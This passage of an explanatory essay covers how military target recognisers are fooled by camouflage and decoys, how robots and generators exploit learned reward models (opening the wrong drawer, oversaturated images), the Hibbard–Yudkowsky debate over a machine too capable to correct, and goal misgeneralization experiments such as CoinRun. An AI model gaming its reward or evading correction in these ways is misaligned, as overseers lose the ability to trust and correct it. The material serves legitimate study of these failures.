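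Ordinary paint does little to a radar echo, so an attack on a SAR recogniser has to change the echo in some other way. Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, added the calculated echoes of small reflectors to MSTAR images and caused networks to misidentify the vehicles. The experiment was digital, so it doesn't show that a crew could place real reflectors on a vehicle accurately enough to work when the radar might view it from any side.

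These results are measurements, unlike the claims about tyres and stripes, but the researchers could run the network, or a similar one, as often as they liked while they calculated the pattern. An army may lack that access, and a pattern made for one network may work poorly on another. Armies therefore have a reason to keep their recognisers secret, although enemies do recover weapons. The War Zone reported in 2023 that Russia had recovered a fairly intact Storm Shadow missile, which also finds its target by matching infrared images.

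### Are people harder to fool?

Decoys fooled people long before anyone built a recogniser. The crews in the 1995 test and the pilots over Kosovo attacked false targets, so a recogniser that accepts a good decoy has not necessarily learned a bad rule. A picture of a well-made inflatable tank may show no sign that the tank is inflatable, and then no rule based on the picture alone could reject it.

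Tyres and stripes, by contrast, leave plenty of evidence in the picture. In Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* (2026), Humphreys points out that the stripes don't fool people, and pilots had no trouble with the tyres. When a change defeats a recogniser but not a person looking at the same image, the fault lies in the learned rule. Designers can test for this by showing the altered images to analysts and the recogniser under the same conditions. If only the analysts succeed, better training can help the recogniser. If both fail, the designers need a different sensor or more information about the area.

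A decoy that fools one pilot may not fool another, but a hundred drones with the same software will tend to make the same error from the same angle. An opponent who finds one pattern that works can therefore use it against all of them.

### Several sensors

A disguise that works for one sensor often fails for another. According to the Army manual, light foliage can completely hide a vehicle from the eye but be transparent to imaging radar. As cut branches wilt, they stop matching living plants in near-infrared light and give the position away. Robitaille notes that decoys often do not give off the right heat. In a comment for the France 24 article, an analyst at RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, said that how well the stripes work would depend partly on the combination of cameras with thermal sensors.

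How much a second sensor helps depends on how the designers combine its output with the camera's. The table adds a thermal sensor to the earlier example of ten launchers and 40 decoys. This sensor accepts 90% of the launchers and 30% of the decoys, and its errors are assumed to be independent of the camera's. The last column shows the results if the opponent also paints its launchers, so that the camera accepts only 30% of them.

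| Rule for accepting an object | Launchers accepted | Decoys accepted | Share that are real | Launchers accepted after painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9 | 24 | 27% | 3 |
| Both sensors must accept | 8.1 | 7.2 | 53% | 2.7 |
| Either sensor may accept | 9.9 | 28.8 | 26% | 9.3 |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes most decoys, but then an opponent can hide a launcher by defeating either sensor. Accepting an object when either sensor reports it makes camouflage much harder, but a decoy needs to fool only one of them. Designers can compromise between the two rules, but the opponent can then concentrate on whichever attack is easier.

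Assuming independence is also optimistic, because opponents build decoys for more than one sensor. Robitaille describes an inflatable copy of a rocket launcher with heat sources inside and fabric that imitates the real launcher's radar echo. If every decoy that fooled the camera also fooled the thermal sensor, the second sensor would remove none of the 24. Such decoys cost more than painted plywood, so the extra sensor at least makes deception more expensive.

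### Retraining against repainting

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life". The developers would have to retrain the recogniser on thousands of images of vehicles with the new paint, and the Russians could then change the pattern again. His laboratory reports that Ukrainian forces say they are continuously adapting.

The speed of each side matters more than whether a remedy exists. Suppose that the developers need $r$ days to field a recogniser that copes with a new pattern, and that the opponent then needs $p$ days to replace the pattern. If each pattern works fully until the retrained system arrives, the camouflage is effective for a share of the time equal to

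$$\frac{r}{r+p}$$

In Moore's example, retraining takes six months, and the day after it ends the Russians replace the tyres with something else. The camouflage would work for about 180 of every 181 days. If retraining took two weeks and repainting took six weeks, the camouflage would work a quarter of the time. Moore wanted the soldiers who notice a change to be able to label new images and get a model retrained without waiting for a distant developer.

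Some of Maven's retraining took only a night, but collecting the images can take much longer. The recogniser is bad at finding striped lorries until it has been shown some, so people have to find the first few thousand examples. Repainting a whole fleet also takes time, during which the developers can photograph the lorries already repainted.

Retraining can also create a new weakness. If every striped object in the new images is a lorry, the system learns to rely on the stripes. An opponent could then spread striped sheets over empty fields as decoys and paint its lorries green again to hide them. To prevent this, the developers would have to add images of striped objects that are not lorries and keep images of plain lorries in the collection.

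## Rewarding an agent with an image classifier

Decoys can come from a robot's own training as well as from an enemy. If engineers train a robot to raise an image classifier's score, it can find, by trial and error, scenes that the classifier wrongly accepts. Engineers take this risk because many goals are easier to photograph than to define. For example, it is hard to write a formula that determines from pixels whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box, but anyone can drape the cloth and take a picture.

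### From pictures to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, tries out actions and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, so that actions leading to high rewards become more frequent. To give the agent a goal in pictures, engineers train a success classifier to separate images of the finished task from other images, and use its output as the reward. A common choice is

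$$r(s)=\log p(y=1\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state, often just a camera image, and $p(y=1\mid s)$ is the classifier's probability that it shows success. The reward is 0 at a probability of 100%, −2.3 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. A rise from 1% to 10% therefore raises the reward as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, which gives the agent some guidance while it is still far from the goal.

Training pushes the agent towards any state the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the states that a robot reaches by chance. In 25,000 steps of practice, the robot would reach about 25 such states, and training would then make the actions that led to them more frequent. If the classifier were only used to monitor the scene, its error rate would stay at one in 1,000.

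In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues call this exploiting the classifier. They argue that a classifier trained once, in advance, is safe only if its negative examples cover every state the agent could reach. Designers of tank recognisers face the same difficulty in collecting every combination of cues, but an agent rewarded by a classifier also seeks out the combinations missing from the examples.

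### Using the agent's own states as negatives

The agent's experience can supply the missing negatives. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method called VICE that repeats three steps, starting from a user's examples of the finished task:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records the states it reaches.
2. The classifier trains to separate the user's examples from those recorded states.
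3. The policy trains to increase the reward that the updated classifier gives.

If the agent finds a decoy, the decoy becomes a negative example in the next round and its score should fall. But the agent's real successes also become negatives. Fu and colleagues allow for this by giving the classifier a fixed form,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}\qquad\qquad r(s,a)=\log D-\log(1-D)=\log p_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

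where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The learned part, $p_\theta$, should in theory settle at the probability of success, and the last term is a bonus for varied actions. At that point the classifier may be unable to tell the agent's successes from the user's examples, but $p_\theta$ still rewards them.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negatives came from random actions, and with a true reward signal of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, when the agent was supposed to reach the goal and stay there.

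| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" walking to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a block | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal and hardly got closer with the fixed classifier. VICE beat the true signal on two tasks, probably because the true signal gives no guidance until the agent happens to enter the goal region. The distances do not show how much of the fixed classifier's failure came from exploitation, since a classifier can also give poor guidance without producing false positives.

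### Asking a person about the highest scores

Thousands of success examples are a lot to ask of someone who wants a robot to shelve a book. Singh and colleagues started with 80 and had the robot ask for more labels as it practised. At fixed intervals, the program picked the state with the highest score since the last question,

$$k=\arg\max_t\ \log p(y=1\mid s_t)$$

and a person said whether it showed success. Programs that choose their own questions often ask about the cases they are least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well, because the classifier does not need to be right everywhere. It needs to stop accepting failures, and those failures are among its highest scores.

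They tried the questions alone, VICE alone and the two together on a real robot arm, with ten test trials per task.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

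The person labelled at most 0.4% of the states, and each task took 90 minutes to four hours of practice. In the combined method, only the person's "yes" answers, which confirmed real successes, added anything, because VICE already counted every state the robot visited as a negative. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from the fixed classifier is too large to be luck.

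### Predicting success from examples alone

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, removed the separate reward. In their version of example-based control, the user again supplies only examples of success, but the classifier $C$ estimates whether an action will lead to success later. Its odds should satisfy

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

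where $e_t=1$ means that the task is done at time $t$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. The classifier never needs to know $p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$. It trains towards 1 on the user's examples, and on every other state towards a value that depends on its own prediction one step later. Confidence thus spreads backwards from the finished task to the actions that lead there, which is why the method is called recursive classification.

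With 200 examples per task, Eysenbach and colleagues' method learned to hammer a nail and to pick objects from a bin. None of the rival methods made any progress on either task. The method worked from measurements of the objects' positions in those tasks, and it struggled to learn similarly difficult tasks from images. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated even when the policy worked.

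They point out an ambiguity in success examples that no algorithm can remove. Suppose a user tries to tidy up 200 times, succeeds 100 times, and photographs each success. The object is on a high shelf in 80 photographs and on a low shelf in 20. If the user tried the high shelf 160 times and the low one 40 times, each works half the time. If the user tried each shelf 100 times, the high one works 80% of the time and the low one 20%. The photographs are the same in both cases and don't show the failed attempts, so the agent has to assume how often each shelf failed.

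### Describing the goal in words

A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, lets a user replace the photographs with a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that turns both images and texts into lists of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the two lists,

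$$R(s)=\frac{\mathbf t\cdot\mathbf v(s)}{\lVert\mathbf t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v(s)\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf t$ comes from the sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and $\mathbf v(s)$ from an image of the agent. The exemplars are still there, but they are now the captioned pictures on which someone trained CLIP years earlier, and the user has no control over them.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, and one of them judged 100 recordings of each. The humanoid learned five poses perfectly by this measure, put its hands on its hips in 64% of recordings, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. It knelt successfully in only 36% of recordings with the simulator's original colours, compared with 91% after the researchers made the colours more realistic. The size of the model mattered even more, as the humanoid always learned to kneel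 with the largest public CLIP model but never did with three smaller ones. The researchers left open how well such rewards withstand an agent that trains hard against them.

### General reward models for robots

By 2026, researchers were training vision-language models specifically to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 existing and new models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, and none did well on every kind of task. Most public recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by changing the instruction paired with a successful video, or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. Their two models, trained on such data, ranked first and fourth.

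In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. It learned to estimate progress and success in each frame and to judge which of two recordings better completes a task. Some training examples paired an instruction with a video of a different task, and the model had to give these a progress score of zero. A model trained this way should detect when a robot does the wrong thing.

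Such models do not seem to follow instructions very closely. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same recording.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what a robot learns when trained against these models. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The simulator recorded which drawer moved, but the reward model saw only images. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, after 5,040 practice attempts per run.

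| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was done | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement in every row. Each figure is uncertain by three to five points, so wrong-drawer failures clearly rose under both reward models, but the 1.6-point change in the last row could be chance. On a physical robot, Luo and colleagues counted wrong-drawer failures in 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

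Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But only about a sixth of those failures involve the wrong drawer. Robometer scores the success above these failures just 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 91% for the rest. The overall figure is high because most of the failures are easy ones, in which the robot achieves very little.

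Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is one attempt, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Under mild training, any outcome whose average reward exceeds the overall average becomes more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes should grow. Putting these averages into the formula with $1/\beta=2$, a value chosen to match the amount of change, gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured figures were 27% and 25%. The reward model therefore does not have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only has to prefer it to doing nothing much.

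Engineers can use this to check a reward model before training. They let the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, label them, score them with the reward model, and see whether a particular kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a bright red cube that stood beside a nearly identical one. Training against Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement the check had flagged, and eliminated them in the other two.

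They also found a fix for training in a simulator. After each attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, re-renders the images and has Robometer score those, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work, because the robot often nudges the other drawers when it succeeds.

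The evidence covers two tasks in simulation and one on a real robot. The check also works only for failures that someone has thought to label. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two results are compatible, because Luo's policies did become more successful, and Lee's measure would not have counted the wrong drawers separately.

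### Smiling faces

The argument about machines that exploit a learned goal predates these experiments. In 2001 the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should feel "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour.

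Yudkowsky objected in a 2006 draft book chapter that if the recogniser classed a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human, a superintelligence built around it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, replied that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face. He also called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, because they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

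Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart does not settle which class they belong to. Suppose the training images of smiles are labelled positive, and those of frowns, cats, boats and cars are labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, and so does a rule that also accepts molecular smileys. A machine may detect that a molecular smiley is unusual, but the labels do not determine whether unusual smiles count. The answer is obvious to Hibbard because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and that knowledge is not in the images. The molecular smiley, like the dark tank in the two-cue example, is a kind of image that the collection never contained.

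Hibbard had by then revised his proposal, suggesting in a 2004 paper that machines should keep relearning what happiness looks like and check what they learn by whether the humans they recognise agree. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, saw no relevant difference. He argued that a weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody can label them as failures. By the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it, because a few human frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. *Magical Categories* adds that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not help, since a powerful machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

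Later experiments give both Hibbard and Yudkowsky some support. Rocamonde's humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest model, which fits Hibbard's expectation that better recognisers make better goals. A better recogniser might also avoid Robometer's error. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one, so it had not matched the words to the right drawer. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky not to assume this sort of poor implementation. However, the engineers who built Robometer had included wrong-task examples to prevent such errors, and one that they had missed still emerged in training.

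Singh's method is close to Hibbard's revised proposal, because a person keeps correcting the recogniser while the agent learns. It worked, but the robot arm it was tested on had no way to stop the person from answering "no". Yudkowsky's objection concerns a machine that has become too capable for people to correct, and tests with drawers and mugs cannot show whether a machine would reach that point.

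### Compared with an enemy's decoys

An enemy builds a decoy to make a recogniser fail, but an agent can do so without intending to, because training reinforces high-scoring behaviour whether or not the score is right. An agent can also test many more attempts, with less at risk. Russian crews could judge their striped lorries only by what drones hit, whereas a single one of Luo's training runs scored 5,040 attempts without destroying any lorries.

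In another respect the agent's search is narrower than an enemy's, because the agent can exploit only errors that its own actions sometimes reach. An error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 5,040 attempts, while an error that occurs once in a million has a 0.5% chance. An enemy who understands the recogniser can build a decoy that no robot arm would produce by chance.

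The same limit applies to language models that learn from automatic checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one checker's false acceptance of "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time, because it gave too little advantage. For robots, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a success detector that was wrong at random 10% of the time did no harm, although false acceptances did great harm at higher rates. A test that adds random errors to a reward will therefore understate how much a learner can exploit a consistent error.

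Image generators have the most control over what the reward model evaluates, because they can change every pixel. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes generators that learned to produce oversaturated colours when the reward measured beauty, and distorted lettering when it measured how well software could read the text. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem, and that adding a small model trained to penalise visible flaws helped more.

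New negatives arrive much faster in training than in war. An army has to find the repainted lorries, photograph them and label the pictures, while VICE automatically turns each of the agent's decoys into a negative in the next round. These updates were enough for some of the robot tasks, but similar updates have only partly worked for image generators. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) kept updating the reward against the generator's latest images. The results won 70% of comparisons for image quality in one test, but some of the original rewards' biases remained.

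Adding negative examples doesn't help when a failure and a success produce the same picture. To a camera directly overhead, a mug held just above a coaster may look the same as a mug standing on it. If a person labels that picture a failure, the robot loses its reward for real successes too. The engineers would need a second camera at the side, just as a target recogniser needs a second sensor to tell a good inflatable tank from a real one.

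## Goal misgeneralization: how far the comparison holds

The robots that opened the wrong drawer had a faulty reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known case is almost as simple as the two-cue example of tank shape and brightness.

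### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. On these levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the monsters but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

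An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had a slight effect on them.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often, and raising that share reduced the misses further. Varying the position helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still nearly works when the cheese is close to it.

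"Go right" is also only one possible description of what the CoinRun agents learned. Each agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two were trained together on the same reward but learned different wrong rules. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials.

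### What the definition requires

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learned system. By their definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal in a new situation if it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well, though they call this account of capability provisional. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

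In one of their examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it is not given at the start. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. The table uses this agent to distinguish two kinds of failure, and the boat-racing agent described earlier to illustrate a third.

| Failure | Training feedback | Skills in the new situation | Example |
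|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Wrong | Often intact | The boat circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
| Capability failure | Right | Lost | The agent gets stuck when researchers turn its view upside down |
| Goal misgeneralization | Right | Intact | The agent follows a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, and keeps losing points |

The last agent does worse than one that does nothing, because it uses its skill at navigation to collect penalties.

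Langosco and colleagues had given a mathematical test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$\sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)\;>\;\sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal $R$, averaged over all the goals under consideration. The right side is the probability of the path if the agent only follows a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what is in front of it. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the left side is, on average, larger than the right. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position got a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and paths that mostly wandered at random got 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger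 environments.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, so it never had to go left to reach one and may have lacked some of the skill. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, removed this doubt by using the same questions with different marks. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answers questions marked A correctly and refuses those marked B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Then they rewarded correct answers, but only on questions marked A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions marked B fell from 40% to zero.

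Their explanation treats the model as a weighted mixture of characters. If character $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward $r_i$, and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, training changes the score $\eta_i$ behind that weight at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Alice earns more than the average on A questions, so her weight grows until Bob disappears. The model still has the knowledge to answer B questions, but Alice refuses them. In another version, the researchers marked questions with years. Training on 2025 questions left the model underperforming on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. An army that retrains its recogniser after each new paint pattern could similarly find that the retraining does not help with the next one. However, the researchers deliberately built these characters into the model, so the experiment shows that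 such a failure can happen, but not how often it arises on its own.

Unintended goals can be partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to the agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second.

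Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in a similar maze. Their agent learned to go to a yellow line, and when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether an agent follows color or shape therefore seems to depend on the particular objects and network, so a designer could not safely assume that one system's preference would hold in another.

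### Training on the worst cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when situations that separate the two goals are rare in training. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of maze levels have the cheese away from its usual corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it may well stop at this one.

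The remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy,

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of those. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the loss of 0.01 becomes a loss of up to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy close to the best by this standard cannot misgeneralize badly on any mix of the levels available to the adversary.

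In their experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels in two games and 1% in a third. The strongest adversary worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it used exact regrets, which the researchers could calculate only because the games were simple. With estimated regrets, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. The method also assumes the reward is correct on the unusual levels. For target recognition, the adversary could search a simulator for the vehicles and backgrounds on which a recogniser does worst, but it could not find a cue that the simulator leaves out.

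Designers can also inspect what an agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable tree of yes-or-no questions about nearby squares. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the actual task, and tests with the goal in new places confirmed it. The work calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in those tests, and Shah and colleagues would probably class getting stuck as a capability failure.

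### Do target recognisers fit the definition?

Maven's recogniser missed tanks in snow, and the missile recogniser was right about a quarter of the time from a new angle. Both look like capability failures. To call either one goal misgeneralization, someone would have to show that the recogniser's wrong answers follow another rule. Langosco and colleagues consider the two kinds of failure hard to separate in systems that only label images.

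Some of Shaya's radar results allow a rough check. When the network was shown a vehicle type that had no training images from a steep angle, it named a type that had such images more often than random guessing would have. "Name a vehicle type that has training images from this angle" describes its errors fairly well. But the network that had learned only the ground was nearly useless in new scenes, and nobody has identified another task that it was doing well there.

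A guided weapon, such as the missile that has learned "brightness" and flies accurately to a sunlit lorry, fits the definition better. But engineers write the guidance software separately, so the missile will steer well towards anything its recogniser accepts, even by random error. In CoinRun, one network learned both the skills and the goal, so it was informative that the skills carried over to new levels and the goal did not. For a missile, a better test than accurate steering is whether it consistently selects the same wrong kind of object.

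The definition also requires the missile to be capable of hitting the dark tank. If retraining on a few hundred new images would correct its choice, the fault was in the learned goal. If its camera cannot make out a dark tank, no retraining will help, and it is a capability failure. The silhouettes painted at Engels-2 could have provided a real case, but there is no public account of a missile flying to one.

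A success classifier may generalise badly to new scenes even when all its labels are correct. A robot trained on the classifier's output then receives wrong feedback. The resulting failure, such as the open drawer, is both a generalisation failure in the classifier and specification gaming by the robot.

### The anti-tank dogs

The Soviet anti-tank dogs match goal misgeneralization more closely than most recognisers do, because a dog learns which target to seek and already has the skills to reach it. Trainers kept the dogs hungry and put their food under tanks, so that in battle the dogs would carry a mine under German tanks.

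The better documented failures are mostly failures of capability. About 30 dogs reached the front in the late summer of 1941. Four set off their mines near German tanks, and six ran back and exploded in the Soviet trenches. The training tanks had stood still without firing their guns, so at the front many dogs would not go under a moving tank or fled from the gunfire.

In the famous failure mentioned earlier, dogs sought out Soviet tanks by their smell. Soviet tanks ran on diesel and German ones on petrol. If the story is true, this was full goal misgeneralization, because the reward was right and the dogs could still find and reach a tank, but they went to the wrong one. The usual accounts don't give the number of dogs that did this, so the story is a good illustration of the mistake but can't show how often it happened. According to the same accounts, six dogs damaged five German tanks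 near Hlukhiv, so the smell of diesel cannot have been essential for every dog.

### Reasons to draw lessons from target recognition

Both kinds of failure come from the same gap in the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training does not distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions. The proof shows only that this may happen, not how often it happens with coins or with tanks. To compare the two, researchers could swap the ground behind the vehicle in 1%, 2% and 10% of radar training images and see whether such small shares help as much as randomly placed coins did.

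Held-out tests also hide the problem in both cases. A CoinRun agent tested on new levels with the coin at the end would seem to have learned to get the coin, just as a radar network looks good on new images from the same fields. Even a test under changed conditions can mislead if it reports only an average. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* examined popular tests in which models with better scores on familiar images also scored better on unfamiliar ones. Within some groups of the unfamiliar images, which sometimes made up more than half of the total, models with better scores on familiar images scored worse. Separate scores for each condition would show whether a given system has this problem.

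### Reasons for doubt

Target recognisers have often learned from small collections, such as a few thousand radar images from one place. Size alone is a weak objection to the comparison, because CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels still did not learn to get the coin. Lack of variety is a stronger objection, because two cues will seldom agree in every image of a large, varied collection, and exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to help greatly in CoinRun. This gives some support to Branwen's view that the tank legend exaggerates dataset bias. To settle the point for a particular system, its designers would have to count how often the suspected cues disagree in its training data. Some systems may need exceptions in 10% of the data rather than 2%.

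A second doubt is that recognisers are narrow. A model trained on much of the internet has many other sources of information about what a tank is. SARATR-X shows that broader training on radar images is not enough to remove a shortcut, but it is still a radar model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested 15 models that answer questions about everyday images, using 124 kinds of misleading cue, and the best model got 35% right. The test is harder than ordinary use because it was built from another model's mistakes, and newer models may do much better. Further training on examples of such cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently including on kinds of cue that the training had not covered. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the problem is fading.

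Enemies also disguise their vehicles to defeat recognisers, and most AI systems have no such opponent. Failures caused by camouflage and decoys are therefore a poor guide to failures that occur without one. The failures caused by snow in Ukraine and by the steep view of the missiles involved no deception, so they remain relevant. Anyone drawing general lessons should count the two groups separately.

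The last objection is that language models learn their goals from text, instructions and human ratings, not images. Examples still matter for these models, as Shah and colleagues found with Gopher, a large language model. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model asked for each value before answering. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it often replied, "What's 6?" The prompt also instructed it to give the answer once all the values were known, but the examples had more influence.

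This was a mistake in a prompt, not a lasting goal. Stronger evidence would come from a model that develops an unintended goal in ordinary training, rather than one in which researchers build the goal in, as Barzdukas and colleagues did. Experiments can at least measure which cues a language model tends to use. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* tests 1,326 pairs of text features against each other. For example, a model trained on English code and Spanish prose could use either the language or the kind of text to predict the labels.

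### Asking instead of guessing

If the examples fit several goals, a system could detect this and ask which one its designers meant. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this inductive ambiguity identification in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They introduce it with a version of the tank legend in which the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. They credit this version to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, who told the story differently. They argue that a good classifier should recognise that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

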